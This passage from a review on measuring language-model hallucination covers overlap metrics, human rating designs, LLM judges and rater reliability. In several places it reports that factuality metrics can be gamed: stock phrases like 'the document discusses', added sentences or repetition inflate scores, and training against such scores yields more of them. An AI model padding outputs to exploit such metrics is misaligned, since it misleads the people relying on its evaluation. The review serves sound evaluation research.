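Even the −0.55 overstates how well F1 tracked hallucination, because it depends heavily on BART, which is far from the other eight models in both F1 and error rate. Without BART, the published validation scores give a positive correlation between F1 and hallucination, roughly 0.55 to 0.85 depending on which of two published scores one uses for FiD-RAG, so the retrieval models with higher F1 tended to hallucinate more. Knowledge F1 still has a negative correlation of −0.7 to −0.8. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but F1 seems to have reflected whether a model had access to Wikipedia and little else.

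A later experiment on the same dataset found an even clearer mismatch. Li and colleagues, in their work on eliciting knowledge from pre-trained models, had three annotators label about 100 replies per model for factual errors and took the majority vote. On unseen topics, KnowledGPT and PLATO-KAG both scored 19.6 out of 100 on F1, but about 1% of KnowledGPT's replies contained hallucinations, compared with about 10% of PLATO-KAG's. The exact ratio is uncertain because agreement between the annotators was only moderate (a kappa of 0.415 across all their questions). The annotators also rated PLATO-KAG's replies as more coherent and more engaging, so the model with more errors might well have won a vote on which reply people liked better.

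### What single ratings add

Rating replies one at a time gives each model its own error rate, and a researcher can add another model without rerunning every comparison. To compare $n$ models in all possible pairs takes

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

sets of comparisons. For the nine models in the Shuster test that would be 36 sets, whereas single ratings need nine. Pairs with the answers "both" and "neither" also yield error rates, as in the KILM test, but they become expensive when there are many models.

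Separate questions about a single reply can also show that it is partly right. For a version of RAG-Token with an improved search step, raters found correct information in 97.7% of replies and something false in 20.9%. These add up to 118.6%, so if both percentages refer to the same judgements, at least 18.6% of the replies contained both. In *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (2022), language models continued prompts about recent news. GPT-3's continuations contained true statements more often than those of SeeKeR, a much smaller model that searches the web (58% against 43%), but they also contained false ones more often (62% against 58%). A vote for the better continuation would not have shown both differences.

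The drawback is that raters may become stricter or more lenient over time, which matters less when they judge both models in the same sitting. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, asked crowdworkers to judge four chatbots on preference, humanness and interestingness, and compared single ratings with pairwise ones. The single ratings depended strongly on the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were online, so the researchers had to collect ratings of all four chatbots at the same time. Answers about facts should drift less than answers about taste, but comparing a new model's hallucination rate with one that other raters produced a year earlier would still be risky.

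Smith and colleagues also found that neither pairwise comparisons nor single ratings were better at telling models apart in every case. They compared a chatbot that had to write at least 20 tokens per reply with the same chatbot without a minimum. Workers who saw two whole conversations side by side preferred the longer replies 77% of the time. When workers rated one conversation at a time, the chatbot with longer replies scored higher in only 58% of simulated match-ups. Smith and colleagues think seeing the two conversations together makes the difference in length more obvious. For chatbots that differed in size, single ratings of whole conversations did slightly better than pairs.

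A longer reply usually makes more claims, so if raters prefer the longer of two replies and nobody checks the facts, they may reward the one with more errors. In PoMo, workers often preferred the shorter phrase instead, but neither preference has much to do with accuracy.

### Raters who know the project

Using colleagues as raters has advantages. Smith et al. cite earlier work in which experts agreed with each other more than crowdworkers did and could detect smaller differences between models. Researchers who work on dialogue are also likely to understand what counts as a hallucination without much training.

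But raters from the lab that built the models may know which result their colleagues hope for. Hiding the models' names would not have been enough, because BART, the baseline, retrieves nothing. Its replies came without a retrieved passage, and a rater who noticed this could tell which replies were BART's.

The passages also made the retrieval models' claims easier to confirm. If RAG-Token gave a correct birth year, the evidence could be on the screen. If BART gave a correct year that wasn't in the wizard's passage, the rater had to know it, look it up or answer "unclear". Shuster and colleagues don't mention asking raters to search. Showing every reply with the results of the same independent web search would have removed both problems.

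These effects are unlikely to explain a fall from 68.2% to 17.0%, although they could have exaggerated it. They matter less for the comparison between RAG-Token and FiD-RAG, since both came with a retrieved passage. The small number of replies is the greater worry for that pair.

### How later dialogue studies rated errors

Many later studies kept the single ratings but changed who gave them. For *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (2021), crowdworkers chatted with a model and, after each of its replies, ticked boxes for qualities such as "engaging" and "factually incorrect". They marked as incorrect 7.1% of replies from a BART model without retrieval and 5.3% from a version that searched the web.

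The 7.1% is far below the 68.2% from Shuster and colleagues, although both models were versions of BART-Large. The conversations and training data were different, and the rating method probably matters too. A lab researcher with the source passage on the screen is looking for errors, whereas a crowdworker in the middle of a chat is more likely to notice only those that contradict something they already know. The difference between 7.1% and 5.3% is less than 1.5 standard errors, even with more than 750 replies per model.

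*Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* used the same method and found errors in 9.14% of replies from the first BlenderBot, 4.21% from BlenderBot 2 and 3.94% from SeeKeR. Workers marked 46.49% of SeeKeR's replies as knowledgeable, compared with 27.88% of BlenderBot 2's, so SeeKeR apparently offered facts much more often without making more errors. One reason workers gave for preferring SeeKeR in a separate pairwise test was that it had "more accurate information", but this was their impression from reading the chats. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) kept the same questions for each reply.

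Other human evaluations did include a fact-check. The instructions for *LaMDA* (2022) required crowdworkers to check every factual claim in a reply with a search tool, and to fail the reply if any of its information went beyond what the search results generally agreed on. For *WikiChat* (2023), GPT-4 split each reply into claims, and three people judged each claim against five passages of evidence, with "insufficient information" as a third option. Workers had to score at least 90% on 22 test tasks before starting. These designs test truth much more directly than asking people to tick a box during a chat.

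Studies from 2026 still mostly rate one output at a time. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots for emotional support, records whether each reply contains factual content and whether that content is hallucinated. It scores each conversation separately before averaging, so that long conversations don't dominate the result. *HalluScore* has people label each answer for factual correctness and for faithfulness.

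*SALMONN-duo* (2026) replaces the human rater with a language model that audits recorded customer-service conversations. The prompt tells the model not to judge style or helpfulness and not to use outside knowledge. The model can therefore catch an assistant that misreports an account balance from the company's database, but not a balance that is already wrong in the database.

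## Studies that compare metrics with human labels answer by answer

Most of the comparisons so far pair a model's average metric score with its average error rate, which gives one data point per model. Researchers can learn more by having people label hundreds of individual answers as hallucinated or not, scoring the same answers with a metric, and counting how often the metric agrees with the labels.

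Researchers set a cut-off score and flag any answer that scores below it as hallucinated. Flagging a correct answer is a false alarm, and passing a hallucinated one is a miss. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that are flagged. Cohen's kappa takes both kinds of error into account.

Researchers can also test how well a metric ranks answers without choosing a cut-off. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that the metric ranks a random hallucinated answer as worse than a random correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A metric with a good AUROC can still label answers badly if the cut-off is in the wrong place.

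### Early tests on dialogue

In 2016, Chia-Wei Liu and colleagues compared BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE with people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found weak correlations for Twitter conversations and none for technical-support chat. But the raters judged how appropriate each reply was, not whether it was true.

Later researchers built metrics to check facts. Q² (2021) generates questions from a reply, answers them from the source passage, and compares the two sets of answers. If a reply gives Thierry Henry's birth year as 1931 and the passage gives 1977, the answers to "When was Henry born?" differ, so Q² can detect an error that unigram F1 misses. For the BEGIN dataset (2022), people labelled replies from four models as faithful to a source passage, unfaithful or generic. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues tested Q² on the 10,356 BEGIN replies that were not generic in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*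 (2025). On the replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, Q² scored 0.56 on a ranking measure for which they put random guessing at 0.50.

### Nine hundred answers to factual questions

Valjakka and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence. They had Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answer the same 300 questions, drawn from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA. A human annotator labelled each answer for factual correctness by comparing it with the dataset's short reference answer, and could search the web for any specific claim the reference did not settle. The annotator found hallucinations in 44.7% of Llama's answers, 38.0% of Gemma's and 51.0% of Mistral's. This annotator and a second one agreed with a kappa of 0.81, which is a useful standard for judging the metrics.

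The researchers fitted the cut-offs to the human labels, which gave the metrics an advantage. For each model, they split the answers into three parts, found the cut-off that worked best on two of them, and used it to label the third. They repeated this for each part, so that no answer was labelled using a cut-off fitted to it. This procedure is called cross-validation.

Besides METEOR and ROUGE-L, they tested two methods meant to go beyond matching words. BERTScore compares texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to words in context. Words with similar meanings get similar numbers. An entailment model estimates the probability that the answer follows from the reference. Each cell shows kappa, with false alarms and misses in brackets.

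| Method | Llama (166 correct, 134 hallucinated) | Gemma (186 correct, 114 hallucinated) | Mistral (147 correct, 153 hallucinated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.35 (26, 67) | 0.35 (63, 34) | 0.38 (18, 75) |
| ROUGE-L | 0.35 (25, 68) | 0.47 (26, 46) | 0.39 (12, 81) |
| BERTScore | 0.32 (50, 51) | 0.49 (56, 21) | 0.39 (40, 51) |
| Entailment, cut-off 0.5 | 0.05 (155, 1) | 0.03 (175, 3) | 0.05 (138, 2) |
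| Entailment, best cut-off | 0.38 (62, 32) | 0.22 (91, 31) | 0.40 (34, 57) |

METEOR missed exactly half of Llama's hallucinated answers. On Gemma's answers, it instead produced almost twice as many false alarms as misses. ROUGE-L was slightly better on average, and BERTScore was no better than ROUGE-L. None of the three metrics reached a kappa much above half that of the two people.

Valjakka and colleagues list several benchmark studies that label an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L is below 0.3 or 0.5. The best cut-offs here were much lower, about 0.07 for Llama and Gemma and 0.03 for Mistral, because the models wrote whole paragraphs and the references are often a word or two. In a sample of 140 answers that both annotators had passed, the average length was 48 words. If the reference is one word, a 48-word answer can score at most 2/(48 + 1), or 0.04. A cut-off low enough to pass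 that answer will also pass most false answers that contain a word from the reference, which is why ROUGE-L missed so many.

The entailment model had the opposite problem. At the usual cut-off, it flagged 93% of Llama's correct answers. For example, one question asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference is "Melbourne". A model answered that it flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. That is true, but it doesn't follow from the reference, because the word "Melbourne" alone doesn't imply anything about a river or a state. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 helped, but kappa still didn't exceed 0.40, and the researchers chose that cut-off using the same answers they tested it on.

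### Judges that answer the wrong question

Seven LLM judges, which are language models prompted to label each answer, labelled the same 900 answers. The main experiment compared two prompts. The first instructed the judge to assess faithfulness to the reference without using outside knowledge. The second instructed it to assess factual correctness and not to count a claim as a hallucination just because it was absent from the reference. The table shows the judges' kappa with the human labels under the first prompt and then the second.

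| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.39 → 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.38 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.48 | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.21 → 0.43 |
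| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.28 → 0.22 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers. Across the answers from all three models, switching to the correctness prompt cut GPT-5.4's false alarms from 381 to 76 but raised its misses from 4 to 47. GPT-5.4 arguably followed the faithfulness prompt well, since nearly every paragraph contains something that a one-word reference does not support. Its flags count as false alarms only because the human annotators labelled answers for truth. Claude Opus 4.7 did well with either prompt, apparently because it let harmless additions pass even when the instructions were strict. Valjakka and colleagues don't know why the two models differed.

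The correctness prompt was also longer and more structured, which could have explained the improvement. To check, the researchers wrote a short correctness prompt and a structured faithfulness prompt, then tested all four prompts on GPT-5-mini. Kappa was 0.71 and 0.74 for the two correctness prompts and 0.41 and 0.31 for the two faithfulness prompts, so whether the prompt defined the task as correctness or faithfulness mattered far more than its format.

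A second experiment kept the faithfulness prompt but shortened the answers. The researchers used another model to cut correct answers down to the part that answered the question, without adding words, and people checked the results. The average length of the 138 usable answers fell from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers but only 32 of the short ones, so the extra material caused more than half of these false alarms.

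A weak judge performs poorly even with the right definition. Llama-3-8B passed a check with six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, but then missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers under the correctness prompt.

Long answers were harder for every judge. Under the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A length limit had also cut off 258 answers. On complete answers, Claude Opus 4.7's kappa was 0.81, close to the second annotator's 0.83. On truncated answers, it was 0.58, compared with 0.75 for the second annotator. Most of the truncated answers came from TruthfulQA, so the type of question may also have lowered agreement.

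These labels come from a single annotator, and the references are short. A judge that can read a full source passage might behave differently under a faithfulness prompt.

### A fixed cut-off and long answers

*The Illusion of Progress*, by Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, tested ROUGE-L with the fixed cut-off of 0.3 that earlier studies had used. Three annotators labelled 200 answers that Mistral-7B gave to questions people had typed into Google. ROUGE-L had a recall of 0.957 but a precision of 0.401, and its agreement with the annotators was 0.142. GPT-4o-mini, used as an LLM judge, had the same recall, a precision of 0.736 and an agreement of 0.723.

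The published figures are consistent if "agreement" means Cohen's kappa, and they are precise enough to recover the counts. The annotators found about 70 hallucinated answers among the 200, and each method caught 67 of them. ROUGE-L flagged 167 answers in total, and the judge flagged 91. Flagging all 200 would have given a precision of 0.35, only slightly lower than ROUGE-L's.

The abstract and the table in *The Illusion of Progress* both show that ROUGE had low precision. A sentence in the preprint reverses the result, stating that ROUGE has high precision and fails to detect many hallucinations. The conference version corrects that sentence, but the next paragraph still refers to ROUGE's "high precision".

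Janiak and colleagues chose many of the 200 answers because ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed on them, so the two kappas do not show how well either method would do on a typical set of answers. The counts imply that the two methods disagreed on between 76 and 130 answers, and that the annotators sided with the judge in at least 79% of those cases.

Most of the false alarms came from length. For an answer of $o$ words and a reference of $r$ words, ROUGE-L can be at most $2r/(o+r)$, so an answer can reach a cut-off $c$ only if

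$$o \le r\left(\frac{2}{c}-1\right)$$

With $c$ = 0.3, an answer can be at most 5.67 times as long as the reference to pass. If the reference is one word, any answer of six words or more is flagged, whatever it contains. For example, one question asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". The model's twelve-word answer gives the right year and names Jane Austen, but it scores 2/13, or 0.15. The answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and passes, although the reference is "24 episodes".

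Shorter answers reduce the problem. When the researchers put example questions with brief answers into the prompt, ROUGE's precision against the judge's labels rose from 0.63 to 0.74 for Mistral and from 0.73 to 0.87 for Llama. This comparison covers all the answers from three datasets but uses no human labels.

### Detectors scored with bad labels

Errors in the labels also affect research on hallucination detectors, which try to spot false answers without a reference. Some detectors use signs of uncertainty, such as low probabilities for the words the model wrote or answers that change when the model tries again. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and many had used ROUGE to label them.

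Janiak and colleagues scored a set of detectors twice, with labels from ROUGE-L and with labels from the LLM judge. These are the AUROC values for Mistral's answers to the Google questions, with no examples in the prompt:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | LLM judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies across repeated answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |
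| Eigenscore (how consistent repeated answers are inside the network) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Effective rank (how varied the network's internal states are) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Perplexity went from looking useful to being only a little better than chance. The paper reports a 45.9% drop, but this divides the difference by the new value. Dividing by the old value gives 31%. The change in ranking is at least as important, because semantic entropy was the worst of the five by the ROUGE labels and the best by the judge's.

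With ROUGE labels, answer length alone beat every real detector in the table. This makes sense if ROUGE mostly labelled long answers as false. A detector that responds to length would then score well without detecting anything false. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.89 for Mistral. In another test, repeating the sentences of an answer four times raised the measured AUROC on these questions from 0.852 to 0.964 without changing any facts.

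The pattern was weaker for Llama. Averaged over three datasets, perplexity scored slightly higher with the judge's labels (0.725) than with ROUGE's (0.715). Length also carries some information about accuracy. According to the judge, a model's accuracy was 69.7% when the researchers asked it to be as brief as possible and 60.4% when they asked for long answers. But Valjakka and colleagues found that LLM judges agree less with people on long answers, so the judge's mistakes could account for some of this drop.

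### Metrics built for factuality

If overlap is the problem, metrics trained to detect unsupported claims should do better. Kulkarni and colleagues tested several of these on BEGIN and on HaluEval, a dataset of correct responses and false ones generated by ChatGPT.

Few of the metrics worked on both BEGIN and HaluEval. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue to detect unfaithful replies, scored 0.83 on BEGIN's Wizard of Wikipedia replies but only 0.49 on HaluEval's conversations, slightly worse than guessing. The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each label and gives more weight to the more common label. Q² did well on HaluEval's questions and poorly on its conversations. GPT-4o-mini, again used as a judge, had the best average at 0.74, with scores from 0.66 to 0.84.

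Some of the higher scores did not show that a metric could detect hallucinations. A "consistency" score from UniEval, a set of trained evaluators, reached a weighted F1 of 0.75 on BEGIN's conversations about films, but at its best cut-off it flagged 2,949 of the 2,950 replies. About 83% of the replies were hallucinated, so a program that flagged every reply would also get 0.75, with a kappa of zero.

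Kulkarni and colleagues also had 37 language models of up to 70 billion parameters write new answers and replies. Nobody labelled these by hand, so they show where the metrics disagree but can't establish which metric is right. For example, Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their similarity to the source text, but Critic and the LLM judge gave them good scores.

The study does not compare ROUGE or Knowledge F1 with the human labels, so it does not show whether specialised metrics beat word overlap. Janiak and colleagues made a similar comparison, but used their LLM judge's labels instead of human ones. Across the three datasets, with no examples in the prompt, ROUGE had an average AUROC of 0.878 on Llama's answers and 0.825 on Mistral's. UniEval's factuality score got 0.830 and 0.706, and SummaC, which is based on entailment, got 0.782 and 0.778. ROUGE therefore ranked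 answers to short factual questions better than two metrics designed to check facts. This is compatible with its very low precision in the human study, because AUROC does not depend on the choice of cut-off.

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) investigated why such metrics fail. They tested five specialised metrics and GPT-4o-mini as a judge, mostly on summaries, which count as factual if the source supports them. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. All six methods did best on the summaries that this classifier confidently got right, and worse on those it got wrong. This suggests that the methods rely partly on the same features, although the examples that mislead the classifier may also be hard for other reasons.

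The next test compared the effect of correcting an error in a summary with the effect of making harmless edits. Only the correction should change an ideal metric's score. Corrections barely changed the scores from QuestEval, which, like Q², uses questions and answers. For most of the other metrics, adding a random sentence from the source to the faulty summary raised the score at least as much as correcting the error.

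Even adding meaningless text to a summary could raise its score. The phrase "the document discusses" is common in summaries that score highly, so the researchers added it to the end of others. On several specialised metrics, stock phrases like this raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as a real correction. In one example the researchers picked out, the score for a claim about water having "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 on MiniCheck, a trained fact-checking model. Anyone who uses such a score to train or select a system risks getting more of these phrases.

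GPT-4o-mini was the most robust of the six, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge when it should have used the source. The researchers gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain false statements, along with one summary that repeated the false statement and another that gave the true fact. Only the first is faithful to the article. GPT-4o-mini scored the second higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake with unaltered articles. The effect is small, and preferring the true fact would be an advantage in a test of factual correctness. But it could matter for recent news, where the source may be right and the model's knowledge out of date.

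### Hotel descriptions, where word overlap did well

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) reports a result that goes against most of the others. The study used one-sentence "highlights" that a language model wrote from hotel descriptions, such as "Shop in the Mall of the Emirates thanks to the hotel's convenient location". For each of 120 highlights, about 20 people judged whether it contained an error. The share of people who found one had a rank correlation of 0.63 with simple word overlap, 0.57 with BERTScore and 0.56 with the recall version of ROUGE-L. Only an entailment model did better, at 0.67. The choice of entailment model was critical, since an older one got 0.08.

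The overlap here is with the source description, not with a human-written highlight. A faithful highlight has to take its facts from the description and usually takes some of its words too, while an invented one tends to introduce new words. To test whether annotators were paying attention, the researchers used a false highlight that described views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Word overlap easily catches that error, but it would probably miss a highlight that said the hotel was five minutes' drive from the mall instead of five minutes' walk. When the facts come from the model's memory, as with the KILM appositives, there is no source text to compare with.

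Schmidtová and colleagues also conclude that LLMs are unreliable judges of these highlights. In a second experiment, people and three models were asked to mark the exact words that were wrong in 496 highlights. GPT-4o marked far too much and o3-mini far too little. This evidence is weaker than the result for word overlap, because only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample found that slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. The two experiments also used different labels and tasks, so they don't directly compare word overlap with the LLM judges.

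### From single labels to a choice between models

These studies cover question answering, summaries and some dialogue, and nearly all their labels are for single outputs. None of the studies covers appositives or has people compare two outputs and check the facts in both. Someone choosing between two models needs to know which one hallucinates less, and a metric with many errors could still rank them correctly if it made the same errors on both models' outputs.

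The counts that Valjakka and colleagues publish make it possible to check. Adding false alarms to the hallucinated answers that a method caught gives the total number it flagged, and so the hallucination rate it would report for each model:

| Labels from | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| METEOR | 31.0% | 47.7% | 32.0% |
| ROUGE-L | 30.3% | 31.3% | 28.0% |
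| BERTScore | 44.3% | 49.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 44.3% | 35.7% | 52.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, correctness prompt | 20.7% | 22.3% | 12.7% |

Gemma had the fewest hallucinations, but METEOR and BERTScore rank it worst of the three models. ROUGE-L ranks Mistral best, although it had the most hallucinations, and Llama-3-8B as a judge exactly reverses the correct order. GPT-5.4 ranks the models correctly under both prompts, but its rates under the faithfulness prompt are implausibly high. The researchers fitted the metrics' cut-offs separately for each model, and a common cut-off would give different rates. But someone without human labels would have no good way to choose a common cut-off.

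Metrics can match human labels more closely when the systems differ more clearly or the answers are more uniform. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions that need local knowledge, system-level BLEU and ROUGE-L scores on text questions correlated above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness, probably because many of the answers contain names, which leave little room for different wording.

LLM judges also have a bias that appears only when they compare texts. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that LLM judges prefer summaries written by language models to those written by people, and that the preference is stronger when the two summaries share fewer words. A program's appositive often has no words in common with the journalist's, so a judge choosing between them could favour the program's for reasons unrelated to factual accuracy.

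## How reliable the human judgements are

Researchers who test a metric or an LLM judge usually treat human labels as the correct answers. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) describes this use of human evaluation as increasingly common. If the raters miss errors, both the comparison of two models and the choice of a metric will be less reliable. Several groups have therefore tested the raters, for example by giving them text with known faults or by repeating an evaluation with new people.

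### Votes on answers with planted errors

Public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena show visitors two models' answers to the same question and ask which is better. Visitors can check the facts if they want to, but they don't have to. Rankings of this kind have often used Elo ratings, a system from chess. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

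where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. After each vote, a model's rating rises if it did better than expected and falls if it did worse. Two models with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 100 points raises it to 0.64.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether votes like these penalise false statements. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, some contained planted factual errors, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each type came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. For a question about the best ways to deal with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

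On Mechanical Turk, 377 workers compared the versions in pairs and chose the better one or called a tie. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Every version started with an Elo rating of 1000, and the table gives the ratings for some of them.

| Version | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
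| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammar mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 |

The crowd rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones. Under the Elo formula, the crowd's ratings give the long answers an expected score of 0.58 against the short ones, while the experts' ratings give the short correct answers 0.69. The experts also separated the long correct answers from the long ones with major errors much more clearly, with an expected score of 0.83 for the correct answers, compared with 0.59 for the crowd.

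Workers could have doubted the advice about coffee without looking it up, so the lack of fact-checking can't be the whole explanation. Many probably read too quickly, or cared more about length and fluency. Wu and Aji had admitted only workers with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate of at least 99%, and made them wait 20 seconds before answering.

The expert ratings are less precise because some versions appeared in as few as 28 expert comparisons. The 25-point difference between a correct answer and one with a minor error could easily be due to chance. The experts took only about two minutes per comparison, which left little time for research. They also tended to favour whichever answer came second. Wu and Aji showed each pair in both orders, which keeps this tendency from favouring one version.

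Asking about accuracy separately can't reveal errors that the rater hasn't noticed. Wu and Aji asked separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language, but this didn't help the crowd. When workers simply chose the better answer, the long correct answers had an expected score of 0.58 against long answers with several minor errors. On the accuracy question, the score was only 0.53. For the experts, it was 0.69 both times. The crowd also gave the short correct answers and the short answers with major errors almost the same accuracy rating (963 and 955).

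### Raters told to look things up

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The raters were native English speakers on Prolific, another website for paid studies. They saw two responses at a time, such as summaries of news articles or answers to how-to questions, and marked whether each contained any of seven kinds of error.

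The researchers also gave the models hidden instructions to write in a particular style, such as "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They then labelled 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding responses where the model refused to answer.

| Style | Crowd | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
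| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

In responses written without a style instruction, the crowd found factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did, and in assertive responses less than a tenth as often. The crowd therefore recorded the lowest error rate for assertive text, while the researchers found twice as many errors in it as in cautious text.

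The researchers' labels are an imperfect standard because the researchers designed the experiment and knew what they were looking for. They also labelled only about 60 responses in each style, so the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% is only about 1.6 standard errors. But the gap between the crowd and the researchers on assertive text is much too large to be due to chance.

Pay and time probably explain part of it. Workers received £0.60 per pair, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes per pair on 14 yes/no decisions and two overall scores. That isn't enough time to look up the claims in two long responses.

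Combining the labels by majority vote may also have hidden some errors. Four people judged each response, and the most common answer counted. This works well for removing careless clicks, but if one rater searched and found a mistake that the other three missed, the response still passed.

In an earlier experiment in the same study, Hosking and colleagues planted control items to check that workers were paying attention. In these pairs, one response came from the same model but answered a different request. Workers rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time. This shows that they read the text, but it is weak evidence that they checked facts.

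The control items also revealed a bias. Workers marked the misplaced responses as factually wrong more often than the others, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false, and the instructions told them to judge each error separately. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first, which then affects their answers to the specific questions.

When other raters gave only an overall score from 1 to 5, factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals did. A third group's ratings of assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. Asking raters to check for errors first helps somewhat, since the overall scores of those who had just done so were more closely related to almost every type of error than the scores of those who had not. Even then, a score can reflect only the errors the rater found.

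### How missed errors affect a comparison

Missing errors doesn't necessarily put two models in the wrong order. Suppose that a share $e$ of a model's outputs is false, and that raters flag a share $d$ of the false outputs and a share $f$ of the correct ones. The error rate they report is

$$\text{Reported rate} = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

If $d$ and $f$ are the same for both models, the reported difference is

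$$(e_A - e_B)(d - f)$$

If raters make mistakes at the same rates for both models, they still rank the models correctly on average, as long as they flag false outputs more often than correct ones. But the measured difference between the models shrinks. Suppose 40% of model A's outputs and 30% of model B's are false. If raters catch half of the false outputs and never flag a correct one, they will report 20% and 15%. Detecting this smaller difference takes about two and a half times as many items.

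The ranking of two models can reverse if raters catch a smaller share of one model's errors. In the Hosking experiment, the crowd reported errors at 9% of the researchers' rate for assertive text and 57% for cautious text. If raters caught those shares of the errors, an assertive model with false statements in 40% of its outputs would have a reported error rate of 3.6%, and a cautious model with false statements in 20% would have a reported rate of 11.4%. The cautious model's error rate would appear about three times as high as the assertive model's, when it was actually half as high.

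The KILM test was less exposed to this problem, because appositives usually make one claim and the raters had to search before answering. General impressions are a bigger worry. Raters may have been quicker to call the original BART's output hallucinated when it wasn't an appositive, which would have exaggerated the benefit of the training.

Most of the experiments on raters used models from 2019 to 2023. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, and their remaining mistakes are probably harder to notice without searching. If so, untrained raters will catch a smaller share of them than these experiments suggest.

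### Crowd workers and experts

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers with three English teachers. Both groups rated short stories from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to a prompt, and likability. People wrote 200 of the stories, and GPT-2 wrote the others from the same prompts. The task required careful reading, because GPT-2's grammar was good but its plots often made little sense, though it didn't involve fact-checking.

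The teachers rated the human stories more coherent, with an average of 4.38 against 3.73 for GPT-2. Crowd workers who saw one story at a time gave GPT-2's stories an average of 3.82. Three other groups of workers, on three different days, gave the human stories 4.11, 3.92 and 4.05. From the second day's ratings, a researcher could easily have concluded that GPT-2 wrote almost as coherently as people.

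The workers' speed was part of the problem. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds per story. The teachers averaged 70 seconds for human stories and 87 seconds for GPT-2's. Mechanical Turk's recorded times were too long because workers often accepted several tasks at once and then did them in sequence. One worker had a recorded average of 360 seconds per story but actually took 22.

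Karpinska and colleagues tested two remedies for careless work. Removing the fast workers from the second day's results raised the human stories' coherence from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' score. Stricter entry requirements helped much less. Even among workers with a 99% approval rate and at least 10,000 approved tasks, 35% of the ratings came from people who worked too fast. Clients rarely reject work on Mechanical Turk, so nearly everyone has a high approval rate.

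Expert raters make mistakes too. Two of the teachers re-rated the stories on which they had disagreed most, without seeing their old scores, and then met to discuss them. In about 20% of cases, one of them disagreed with their own earlier rating because of a simple lapse. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories. All three teachers said they had needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a consistent scale, whereas most crowd workers rated only one or two.

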